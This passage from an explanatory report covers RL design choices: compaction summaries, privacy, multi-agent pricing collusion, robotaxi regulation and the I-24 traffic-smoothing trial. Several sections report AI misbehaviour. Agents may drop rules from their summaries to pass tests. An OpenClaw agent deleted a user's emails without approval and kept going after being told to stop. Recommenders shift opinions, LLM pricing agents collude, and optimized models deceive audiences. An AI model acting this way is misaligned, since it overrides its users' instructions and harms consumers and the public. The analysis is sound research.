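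Developers have started using RL to teach models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent writes summaries during training and then has to continue from them. Salle and colleagues report that the company Cursor trains its Composer coding model in a similar way. However, *RECAP* (2026) points out that a reward at the end of the task gives only indirect guidance about what any one summary should keep.

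Such a reward could also favor agents that forget rules. Suppose the tests don't detect copied programs. Agents whose summaries omit the rule against copying may then pass more often, and training would make that omission more common. Designers could avoid the risk by storing rules outside the conversation and inserting them word for word after every compaction, instead of relying on the model to restate them.

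A widely reported case from February 2026 seems to fit this pattern. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. Her screenshots, as Willison describes them, show the agent running commands to delete old emails while she told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

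The incident happened, but its extent and cause are uncertain. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation of the cause is Yue's own. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and hadn't worked out whether she had missed any. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. It may not have read her new messages until it finished a series of commands. The public accounts don't link the failure to RL training.

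### When leaving information out protects people

Some information should stay out of a system even if it would improve performance, such as which of the video app's users are pregnant. Deleting that field from the database isn't always enough. Suppose 2% of users are pregnant, and 40% of them have watched three videos about newborns, compared with 1% of everyone else. Then about 45% of the people who have watched those videos are pregnant, so a recommender can use viewing history in place of the deleted field. Protecting these users would mean restricting the viewing history too, which would make the recommender somewhat less accurate.

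Leaving information out can also improve a policy. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described causal confusion, a problem in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the recordings show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system can learn to brake when the light is on. That rule predicts the driver's actions very well, but it is useless when the system drives, because the light comes on only after the system has braked. If the designer hides the dashboard, the system has to learn when to brake from the road.

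In a test of this idea on Atari games, the expert's previous action was printed on the screen, and systems trained with this extra information played worse. If an expert repeats the previous action 95% of the time, a system can predict the expert's actions with 95% accuracy by always repeating the last one, but a car that followed this rule would never start to brake. The value of past information depends on how the system will use it. The Tempe software needed a record of where other things had been, whereas a record of what the driver had just done misled these imitators.

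An agent learning by RL on the road would get a penalty for failing to brake, which should correct the mistake. An agent that learns only from records, as the AI Clinician did, cannot correct its mistakes this way.

Hiding something from an agent doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence it, though this is a third reason designers leave information out. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender couldn't observe users' political opinions, yet it learned to change them because the change brought more clicks. To remove the incentive, the designer has to keep the change from affecting the reward.

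In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to do this. The designer marks part of the state as "delicate" and trains the agent only on the reward that its actions produce by means other than changing that part. In the earlier video example, three days of unpopular recommendations changed a user's tastes and so increased later viewing. If training treats tastes as fixed, those recommendations bring 2 minutes of viewing a day forever, compared with 5 for leaving the user alone. The agent then has no reason to make them at any discount factor.

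The method needs a model of how the delicate part of the state would behave without the agent's influence, and nobody has a reliable model of this for human opinions. It also doesn't stop a recommender from changing tastes by accident, as happens in Dean and Morgenstern's model.

### Can a company's sensors rewrite the rules of the road?

Gilbert and colleagues' most ambitious claim about pruning is that it can lead to regulatory capture. They begin with a four-way stop, where drivers and pedestrians work out who goes next through eye contact, hand gestures and horns. An automated car might consider only its distance from other vehicles. It then could not distinguish a driver waving it through from one about to pull out if both were equally far away. If a fleet of such cars dominated a city, their sensors would become what Gilbert and colleagues call the primary interface of the road. Other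 people would have to behave in ways the cars could recognize, and public agencies might redesign streets to suit the cars.

The premise is plausible because every driving system leaves some information out, and the failures in Tempe show how serious an omission can be. But the four-way stop is a hypothetical example, and Gilbert and colleagues don't show that any deployed car ignores gestures in this way.

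Dominance is much further off. In October 2026, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated Tesla's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, out of more than 280 million registered vehicles in the United States. Even the 3.2 million cars in the low-visibility investigation are about 1% of the total, and they have human drivers who can wave back. A fleet could still dominate one city with a small national share, so regulators would need to watch local shares.

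The white paper supports the idea that people will have to adapt to the cars with a proposal and a historical analogy. Andrew Ng, then a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, proposed that companies work with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building cars that could handle someone on a pogo stick. His proposal shows that at least one influential person in the industry wanted pedestrians to adapt, but it doesn't show that they did.

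The analogy is jaywalking. Peter Norton's history *Fighting Traffic* describes how American streets changed from places where people could walk freely into places where they had to give way to cars. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit cars to 25 mph. The motor industry campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. Motor clubs popularized "jaywalker" as an insult. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, and a model ordinance from the federal Commerce Department helped spread such rules to other cities.

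Norton's history is good evidence that a new kind of vehicle can change who controls the street. It is weaker evidence about pruning, because the cars of the 1920s had human drivers who could see pedestrians. The industry won by organizing and lobbying, not because its vehicles lacked information. The Tempe case involved both pruning and control of the street, since the software made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk and traffic law prohibited them from crossing there.

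Rules can also be relaxed. California stopped most police enforcement against safe jaywalking in 2023, and New York City legalized crossing outside a crosswalk soon afterward. A self-driving fleet that relied on pedestrians to obey the old rules would have had to adapt.

Federal robotaxi policy offers mixed evidence of regulatory capture. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had certified that these met all applicable safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice issued the same day, opened an inquiry into how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards didn't apply. Tesla's reading of the rules therefore took effect before NHTSA had finished examining it. But a captured agency would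 be unlikely to open an inquiry on launch day, and in October NHTSA also began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones.

Economists might not call the result capture even if every step of the argument came true. George Stigler, whose 1971 paper founded the modern theory, argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in a 2014 book, requiring that the industry intentionally shift regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

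A city that redesigned its junctions because most of its cars couldn't read hand signals would not meet that test if the company had never tried to influence the decision. The result would be closer to a private technical standard that everyone has to follow because one company is so large. Gilbert and colleagues describe the fleet's position as monopoly and monopsony power, the power of a dominant seller or buyer, and antitrust remedies fit that description better than rules against capture.

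The same redesign would count as capture if the company had lobbied for rules that suited its sensors at other road users' expense, much as the motor clubs lobbied for their own interests in the 1920s. Some adaptation would be good policy. If a city repainted faded crosswalks because robotaxis kept missing them, it would be responding to a company's choice of sensors, but pedestrians would benefit too.

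## What happens when several learning systems share one environment?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more learning agents act in the same environment. For example, a robotaxi fleet may share the streets with another company's cars that are also learning, so each fleet's updates change the traffic the other learns from. Similar problems arise when separately trained agents first interact after release.

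### Why the environment doesn't hold still

For a single agent, the probabilities that link a state and an action to the next state usually stay the same throughout training. With a second agent, the next state also depends on what that agent does:

$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_t(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the first and second agents' actions, and $\pi_t$ is the second agent's policy at time $t$. The last term, which describes how the world responds to both actions, stays fixed. But $\pi_t$ changes as the second agent learns, so the first agent faces a changing environment. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

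Suppose an automated car receives a reward of 1 for merging when the car behind yields, −10 for merging when it doesn't, and 0 for waiting. Another company's cars yield 95% of the time, so merging earns 0.45 on average. That company then updates its policy, its cars yield only 80% of the time, and merging earns −1.2 on average. If the first car averages over 1,000 encounters from before the update and 100 from after it, it will still estimate the value of merging at 0.30 and keep merging. It could give recent encounters more weight, but its estimates would then be based on less data.

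Guarantees that hold for a single learner can fail here. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return for every combination of state and action. After each step it updates one cell:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

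The learning rate α sets how much weight the new reward $r$ and the estimated value of the next state get relative to the old estimate. In a fixed environment, Q-learning is proven to find the best policy under certain conditions, including enough exploration. No comparable proof exists for two Q-learners facing each other. They may still settle into good policies, but researchers have to run them to find out.

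The difficulty also depends on how the agents' rewards are related. Warehouse robots that share one reward mainly have to coordinate. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a program can practice against itself. Calvano and colleagues point out that almost everything it learns this way is useful against new opponents. Drivers and shops have goals that partly conflict. For example, two drivers both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. In these cases, what an agent learns with one partner may fail with another.

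A developer who trains all the agents has some control over how much the environment changes for each one. *Kimi K2.5*, for example, froze some of the agents, which kept the environment stable for the one that was learning. Nobody has that control when agents from rival companies meet for the first time on the road or in a market.

### Is multi-agent training a cause of Goodhart's law or a cure?

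Gilbert and colleagues link multi-agent training to Goodhart's law because attempts to control a metric can backfire once other agents learn to respond. Suppose 2,000 drivers an hour can choose between a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, and a side street, which takes 10 minutes when empty and one more minute for every 100 cars. If a navigation app measures 10 minutes on the side street and sends everyone there, the trip will take 30 minutes.

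Multi-agent training could correct this mistake. If the app trains alongside simulated apps that respond to the same measurements, it can learn to expect their reactions. The traffic would then split evenly, and both routes would take 20 minutes. Gilbert and colleagues also call multi-agent training RL's answer to Goodhart's law because the agent now learns from reactions that used to be exogenous feedback.

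The even split makes the app's predictions accurate, but it doesn't save anyone time compared with closing the side street. If only 500 cars used the side street, they would take 15 minutes, the rest would take 20, and the average would fall to 18.75 minutes. Agents that each minimize their own driver's time won't keep to this split, because anyone on the main road could save time by switching. To maintain it, they would need a shared reward or a limit on the number of cars using the side street.

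Gilbert and colleagues also worry that agents could respond to one another faster than regulators can intervene. Their example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms "fed off each other's optimized policies" and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission described a simpler mechanism in their joint report that September. A large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume.

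If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then resold contracts to one another until the volume reached 40,000, the program would sell 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. The crash is a good example of Goodhart's law because the program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and other traders' reactions made that proxy unreliable.

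The 2010 Flash Crash is a poor example of multi-agent RL because nobody has shown that the trading programs involved were RL agents, and the selling program followed a fixed rule. The study that the white paper cites, by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. Programs that react to one another can cause a crash even if none of them learns.

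### When do high prices last?

Studies of pricing provide much better evidence about learning agents. Suppose two shops each set a high or a low price every day. If both choose high, each earns 10, and if both choose low, each earns 6. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 and its rival earns 2. The low price earns more on any single day whatever the rival does, so two agents with a one-day horizon will both choose it and earn 6 each.

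Now suppose both shops start with high prices, and any undercutting leads to low prices forever after. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

$$\frac{10}{1-\gamma} \ge 14 + \frac{6\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is true when γ is at least 0.5. With γ = 0.9, keeping the high price is worth 100 and undercutting is worth 68.

A slow response from the rival makes undercutting more attractive. If the rival takes $k$ days to react, the condition becomes $\gamma^k \ge 0.5$, so γ must be at least 0.71 for a two-day delay and 0.91 for a week. Pricing software can react within minutes. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, give this speed as a reason why algorithms could make collusion easier.

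The calculation shows that high prices can last, but not that learning agents will arrive at them. Always choosing the low price is also stable for the two shops, whatever the value of γ, because neither gains by raising its price alone.

### Can simple learners discover collusion?

Calvano and colleagues tested this with two simulated sellers that used Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.95. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 cells. The sellers couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. They chose prices at random at first, then experimented less over time. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

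They measured the sellers' success with

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit. $\pi^N$ is their profit at competitive prices, where neither could gain by changing its own price alone, and $\pi^M$ is their profit if they priced like a single monopolist. Competition therefore gives 0% and full monopoly gives 100%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation, the average was between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

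High prices don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. In an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, agents kept prices high even when they had no memory or foresight, so they couldn't have been punishing each other for undercutting.

To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.35, the profit measure fell to 16%, and it was also low when the sellers had no memory. These tests are strong evidence that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

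However, such slow learners may not matter much in practice. At the midpoint of the tested settings, the sellers took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Their profits began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its software in simulation before using it. But when the researchers paired trained sellers with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way to coordinate. The measure then rose again quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

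The result also depends on the algorithm. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning algorithms in every pairing, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, usually moved toward competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, a bandit algorithm that favors options it has little data on. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached competitive prices, but when both sellers used UCB, prices stayed close to the maximum.

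UCB doesn't plan ahead, so its high prices can't come from a learned threat to punish undercutting. Calvano and colleagues expect companies to drop algorithms that fail to optimize, which would make this kind of failure a smaller concern. But if two competing companies both earn more because of it, neither has an obvious reason to switch. Customers pay too much whether the high prices come from a learned threat or a failure to optimize, although the remedies may differ.

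### What happened at German gas stations?

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs. Stations didn't disclose whether they used the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and local weather.

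They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed within four weeks, which was true of about 20% of stations. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as expected if the software caused them.

Stations that adopted the software might have had higher margins anyway. To account for this, the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, reasoning that headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if a brand changed its pricing strategy in another way at the same time.

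Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If the normal margin were 8 cents a liter, drivers would pay about 3 cents a liter more. Better demand forecasts should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. According to Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, stations in markets where everyone had adopted it also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow a price increase.

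The researchers never saw the algorithms. Clark and Ershov write that many such products will use RL techniques, but they couldn't establish which stations used them or whether competing stations had bought the same software. The study is therefore good evidence about pricing software, but only indirect evidence about RL. The stations may have separately learned to coordinate, or one supplier may have built a similar response into all their software.

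### Do language models need years of practice?

A language model can start setting prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 periods. It could also leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

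The experiment used two prompts, each run 21 times. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit, but one also included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They were higher without the reminder, and total profits then came close to the monopoly level.

The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset past runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices. The concern in the notes therefore helped cause the high prices, although the researchers don't know how the model acquired this tendency.

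In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model. The average price was 1.79, still about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. The monopoly price was 1.92.

These agents adapted by reading past prices, not by updating their parameters, so the experiments don't involve multi-agent RL, but they do counter the objection that learning takes too long. Fish and colleagues also report that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

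Real competitors differ from each other more than two copies of one model do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in a similar market, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. "Patient" sellers were prompted to seek profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
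| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most of the differences reduced prices but didn't eliminate the increase. A difference in model size had little effect because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, so adding one competitor doesn't reliably lower them.

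Shortening the horizon in a prompt may not prevent high prices, even though two short-sighted sellers priced at about the competitive level. When Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Unlike a discount factor, an instruction in a prompt doesn't have a fixed mathematical effect. The agents mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

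Bichler and colleagues found that the information a model receives and the form of its answer also affect prices. When agents received the full record of rivals' prices and chose one price each period, they could keep prices high. When they received summaries of their own profits and chose a set of probabilities for the next 25 periods, competition between identical agents pushed prices toward the competitive level. An auditor who checked only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

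### What does the law cover?

Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies. Clark and Ershov write that companies that independently adopt pricing software wouldn't be breaking the law in most countries, even if their programs learned to coordinate. Companies can still be liable if they use software to carry out an agreement or to share confidential information.

The most prominent American case is about shared information. It is against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, the US Justice Department and several states sued in 2024, alleging that the company used confidential data from competing landlords and discouraged them from setting rents independently. They also accused it of unlawfully protecting a dominant position.

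On November 24, 2025, the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with these main terms:

- The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit rent reductions or align competitors' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

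The settlement didn't require RealPage to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge has since approved it, according to WSOC-TV, a North Carolina television station. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) dates the decision to May 18, though its summary describes the approval as preliminary. North Carolina's own case was still active when WSOC-TV reported the approval. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states opposing RealPage's argument that the federal deal made their claims moot.

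Renters also sued RealPage and landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly \$360M to renters* that a federal court approved a settlement. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the fund is \$359,925,000 and the settling companies deny wrongdoing.

These cases don't establish that RealPage used RL, or that separate agents had learned to coordinate. The alleged arrangement had one supplier advising many competitors, which existing law can address more easily than coordination learned by separate agents. The settlement's limits on confidential data wouldn't have stopped the simulated sellers in the experiments by Calvano and Fish, because those sellers needed only each other's prices. German gas stations can also see their competitors' prices, because a transparency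 rule requires stations to report them.

Two state laws from October 2025 go further. New York prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that collects rental data from several owners and uses it to recommend prices or lease terms. RealPage challenged the law in court the following month. California's AB 325 covers every industry. It prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and prohibits pressuring anyone to adopt the prices that such an algorithm recommends. It also helps lawsuits survive an early motion to dismiss.

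A California law defines a common pricing algorithm as one that two or more people use and that uses competitors' data to influence prices. Two shops that gave the same language model each other's public prices might meet that definition. But without a conspiracy or coercion, they wouldn't break the law, even if their prices rose as they did in the experiments.

Enforcers may nevertheless expect companies to understand their software. A senior Justice Department official said in 2026 remarks, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A shop owner may struggle to meet this expectation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no, although a GPT-4 model had done so in their experiments.

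### What happens when language models compete for attention or work in teams?

Competition can also harm the audience even when the competitors don't coordinate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and measured how the models' messages changed.

| Setting | Gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
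| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

The harms appeared even when the models were told to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so how much they matter depends on the starting rate. An increase of 188.6% would turn 1 misleading post in 100 into about 3, or 20 in 100 into about 58.

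The results show that optimizing for an audience's approval can make a model less honest, at least with simulated audiences. They are weaker evidence that competition causes the dishonesty, because Williams and colleagues produced similar deception by training a single model on simulated users' ratings. Competition could still make the problem harder to fix, because a company that trained its model to be honest might lose customers to one that didn't.

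Language models working in teams can pass on bad habits even without further training, as cheating spread in Vaid's experiments. Communication can also help competing agents form a cartel. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models used the available communication channels to collude. The agents in Fish and colleagues' own experiments could signal only through prices, so the results may understate the risk in markets where agents can send messages.

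### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Gilbert and colleagues propose three safeguards for multi-agent systems. Designers should show that the system is viable compared with simpler methods, keep losses from spreading, and describe their simulations in enough detail for regulators to check the learned behavior.

Proof that a system is viable needs to cover its effects on people outside it. In the two-shop example, agents that learn to keep prices high raise the shops' combined profit from 12 to 20 a day, which the shops would consider a success but their customers would not. A useful test of agents that set rents or fuel prices would compare both what customers pay and what sellers earn with the results of a simple pricing rule.

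Limiting losses, which Gilbert and colleagues call ring-fencing, works best against sudden failures. During the flash crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterward. A grid operator could limit how much demand one company's smart thermostats may shift at once. If 100,000 homes each switched on 2 kilowatts of heating at the same moment, demand would jump by 200 megawatts. Slow harms are harder to contain this way. For example, rents that rise slightly every month might never trigger an emergency limit.

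Simulations that regulators can check are the most promising safeguard for pricing. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a company's algorithm and test it in a copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov propose similar tests before release. A regulator could force one seller to cut its price, as in Calvano's experiment, and see whether its rival punishes the cut and whether prices then return to a high level. The regulator would have to watch the whole sequence, because an ordinary competitor also responds to a price cut by lowering its price.

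A safe result with one opponent might not hold with another. Calvano's sellers coordinated poorly with new partners at first, so a test against a standard opponent could miss collusion between two sellers that had learned together. With 100 pricing programs on the market, there are 5,050 possible pairs and 171,700 possible groups of three, counting those that include the same program more than once. A regulator couldn't test them all after every update, but it could test the combinations that serve the largest markets, using the same prompts, data and update schedules as the companies.

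Gilbert and colleagues add that designers would need to document in advance how their agents can adapt to other agents' policies. They concede that theory can't yet support this, so the condition may be harder to meet than the safeguards themselves. Until it can, simulations will have to be accompanied by monitoring of real prices and outcomes, because competitors can change their agents soon after a test.

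## How do the four choices combine in one deployed system?

In November 2022, 100 specially equipped cars joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which universities ran with help from carmakers. On 97 of the cars, a policy trained by RL chose the cruise-control settings.

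The team trained the policy in simulation and froze it before the road trial, so only control feedback was automatic during the trial. The engineers supplied the behavioral feedback, because their design let them use one day's test data to choose the next day's controller.

### How a jam starts and how one car can stop it

Stop-and-go waves appear when traffic is dense enough, even without a lane change or a bend in the road to trigger them, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2019). One driver gets slightly too close and brakes. The next driver reacts late and brakes harder. If each dip in speed is 10% larger than the one ahead, a dip of 1 mph grows to about 10 mph after 24 more cars. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the wave moves backward along the road.

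A controlled car can absorb the wave by keeping some room ahead and driving at a steady speed. If the car in front alternates between 5 and 15 meters per second, with ten seconds at each, a car that holds 10 meters per second needs a gap that can vary by 50 meters. The drivers behind it then have no reason to brake.

If each human driver multiplies a dip by $g$, and one car in every $N$ is controlled and passes on only a fraction $d$ of it, the wave shrinks when

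$$d\,g^{N-1} < 1$$

With $g = 1.1$, each controlled car has to remove about 90% of the dip if one car in 25 is controlled, but only 58% if one in ten is.

Researchers had already shown the effect on a circular track in Arizona with 22 cars, one of them automated. A traffic wave formed and became stable after about 90 seconds, and the automated car then removed it. Fuel use fell by 43% according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), and by 39.8% according to the team's poster, *CPS Synergy Collaborative Research Control of Vehicular Traffic Flow*. But the cars drove in a single line, so nobody could cut in between them, as drivers can on a highway.

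### Two related controllers

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the design choices, including reward weights and training settings, but it describes a related controller that the same group tested in simulation. Lee and colleagues list the terms of the deployed controller's reward without giving numbers.

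| | Simulated controller | Controller on the 97 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Acceleration | Cruise control's top speed and following gap |
| Information about the car ahead | Its speed and distance | Whether the sensors detect one |
| Penalties | Fuel, acceleration, extreme gaps, long following times | Fuel, acceleration, extreme gaps, departing from the planned speed |
| Safety layer | Programmed braking and gap-closing | Speed limits and the factory cruise control |

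A central program called the Speed Planner sent both controllers a suggested speed for each stretch of road, based on commercial traffic data. In the trial, it also used reports that the fleet's cars sent every second, and it had its own RL component, which slowed the cars as they approached a bottleneck.

### A horizon of fifty seconds

Lichtlé and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 and let the agent choose a new acceleration once a second. By the usual formula, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, or nearly 17 minutes. But each training episode lasted only 50 seconds, and discounting reduced a reward at the end of an episode by only 5%. The episode length therefore set the horizon, and an auditor who asked only for the discount factor would overestimate the horizon by a factor of 20.

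The researchers made learning easier by repeating each action for ten simulator steps, or one second, which cut each episode from 500 decisions to 50.

A much shorter horizon would probably have undermined the goal of saving fuel across the line of cars. The reward counted the fuel used by the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it. If each driver reacts 1.5 seconds after the one ahead, a change in speed takes 36 seconds to reach the last car. With a 10-second horizon, the reward would include the effect on only the first six followers, while the penalty for opening a gap would apply immediately.

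The Speed Planner looked further ahead, but its commercial data was about three minutes old and gave one average speed for each segment of roughly half a mile. A stop-and-go wave typically moves backward at about 15 km/h, so in three minutes it travels 750 meters, nearly the length of a segment. A car relying on the raw data would therefore meet the wave sooner than predicted. The planner tried to correct for this by predicting current speeds, and in the trial it gave priority to the fleet's own reports.

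### A reward that a parked car could exploit

The simulated controller's reward at each step was

$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar{E}_t - 0.02\,a_t^2 - 0.6\,X_t - 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}$$

Here $\bar{E}_t$ is the average rate of fuel use across the 25 cars, $a_t$ is the controlled car's acceleration, and $X_t$ is 1 if the gap ahead is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. The last term is the gap $h_t$ divided by the speed $v_t$, which gives the following time in seconds. This term applies only when the gap is over 10 meters and the speed is over 1 meter per second.

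The weights determine how the reward trades off different objectives. Following at a six-second gap instead of a two-second gap lowers the reward by an extra 0.02 per step, the same as accelerating at 1 m/s². A step outside the permitted range lowers it by 30 times as much. Lichtlé and colleagues found the weights by searching through combinations and training each with four to eight random seeds.

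The reward included the gap terms because an agent could have satisfied the first two terms by stopping. The reward measured fuel use per second, not per mile, so a stopped car would score very well. The following-time penalty wouldn't have prevented this, because it switched off below 1 meter per second. The limit on large gaps prevented it by penalizing the agent and having a separate program accelerate the car whenever the gap exceeded 120 meters or six seconds, whichever was larger.

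Neither this reward nor the deployed one includes travel time or the number of cars the road carries. In one simulation with lane changes, the controller improved fuel economy by 15.4% but reduced the number of cars carried by 5%. If a lane normally carries 2,000 cars an hour and as many arrive, a 5% reduction adds 100 cars to the queue every hour. The reward excludes the fuel used by most of these cars because they would be too far back.

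The team did consider these effects when choosing what to deploy. It compared 12 car controllers, each with two versions of the Speed Planner, on fuel economy, traffic volume and average speed. This selection was a form of optimization, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiment.

### What the cars could observe

The deployed policy received the car's speed, the planner's target speed, the two current cruise-control settings, and whether the car had detected another vehicle ahead, usually within about 80 meters. The simulated controller also received that vehicle's distance and speed.

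The designers wanted a system that worked with ordinary cars. These cars had forward radar for cruise control, but trade secrets and differences between manufacturers kept the team from getting the readings from every model. These limits determined part of the system's specification.

As a result, the policy received the same observation whether a car 20 meters ahead was braking or a car 75 meters ahead was pulling away. The deployed reward still penalized extreme gaps, which the simulator could measure. The policy could learn settings that usually avoided extreme gaps, but its observations didn't show whether the current gap was extreme.

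Lichtlé and colleagues measured the value of another kind of information, the planner's advice, by removing it. With 4% of cars controlled and no lane changes, the improvement in fuel economy fell from 20.0% to 16.9% on the recording with the most stop-and-go traffic. The controller could therefore achieve most of the improvement with information from the car itself, which is reassuring for a system that depends on a mobile connection.

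### A fleet of cars that trained alone

Lichtlé and colleagues trained one controlled car at a time in simulation. It followed a lead car that replayed a recorded trip on I-24, and 24 simulated human drivers drove behind it. The lead car never reacted to the controlled car, and no cars changed lanes.

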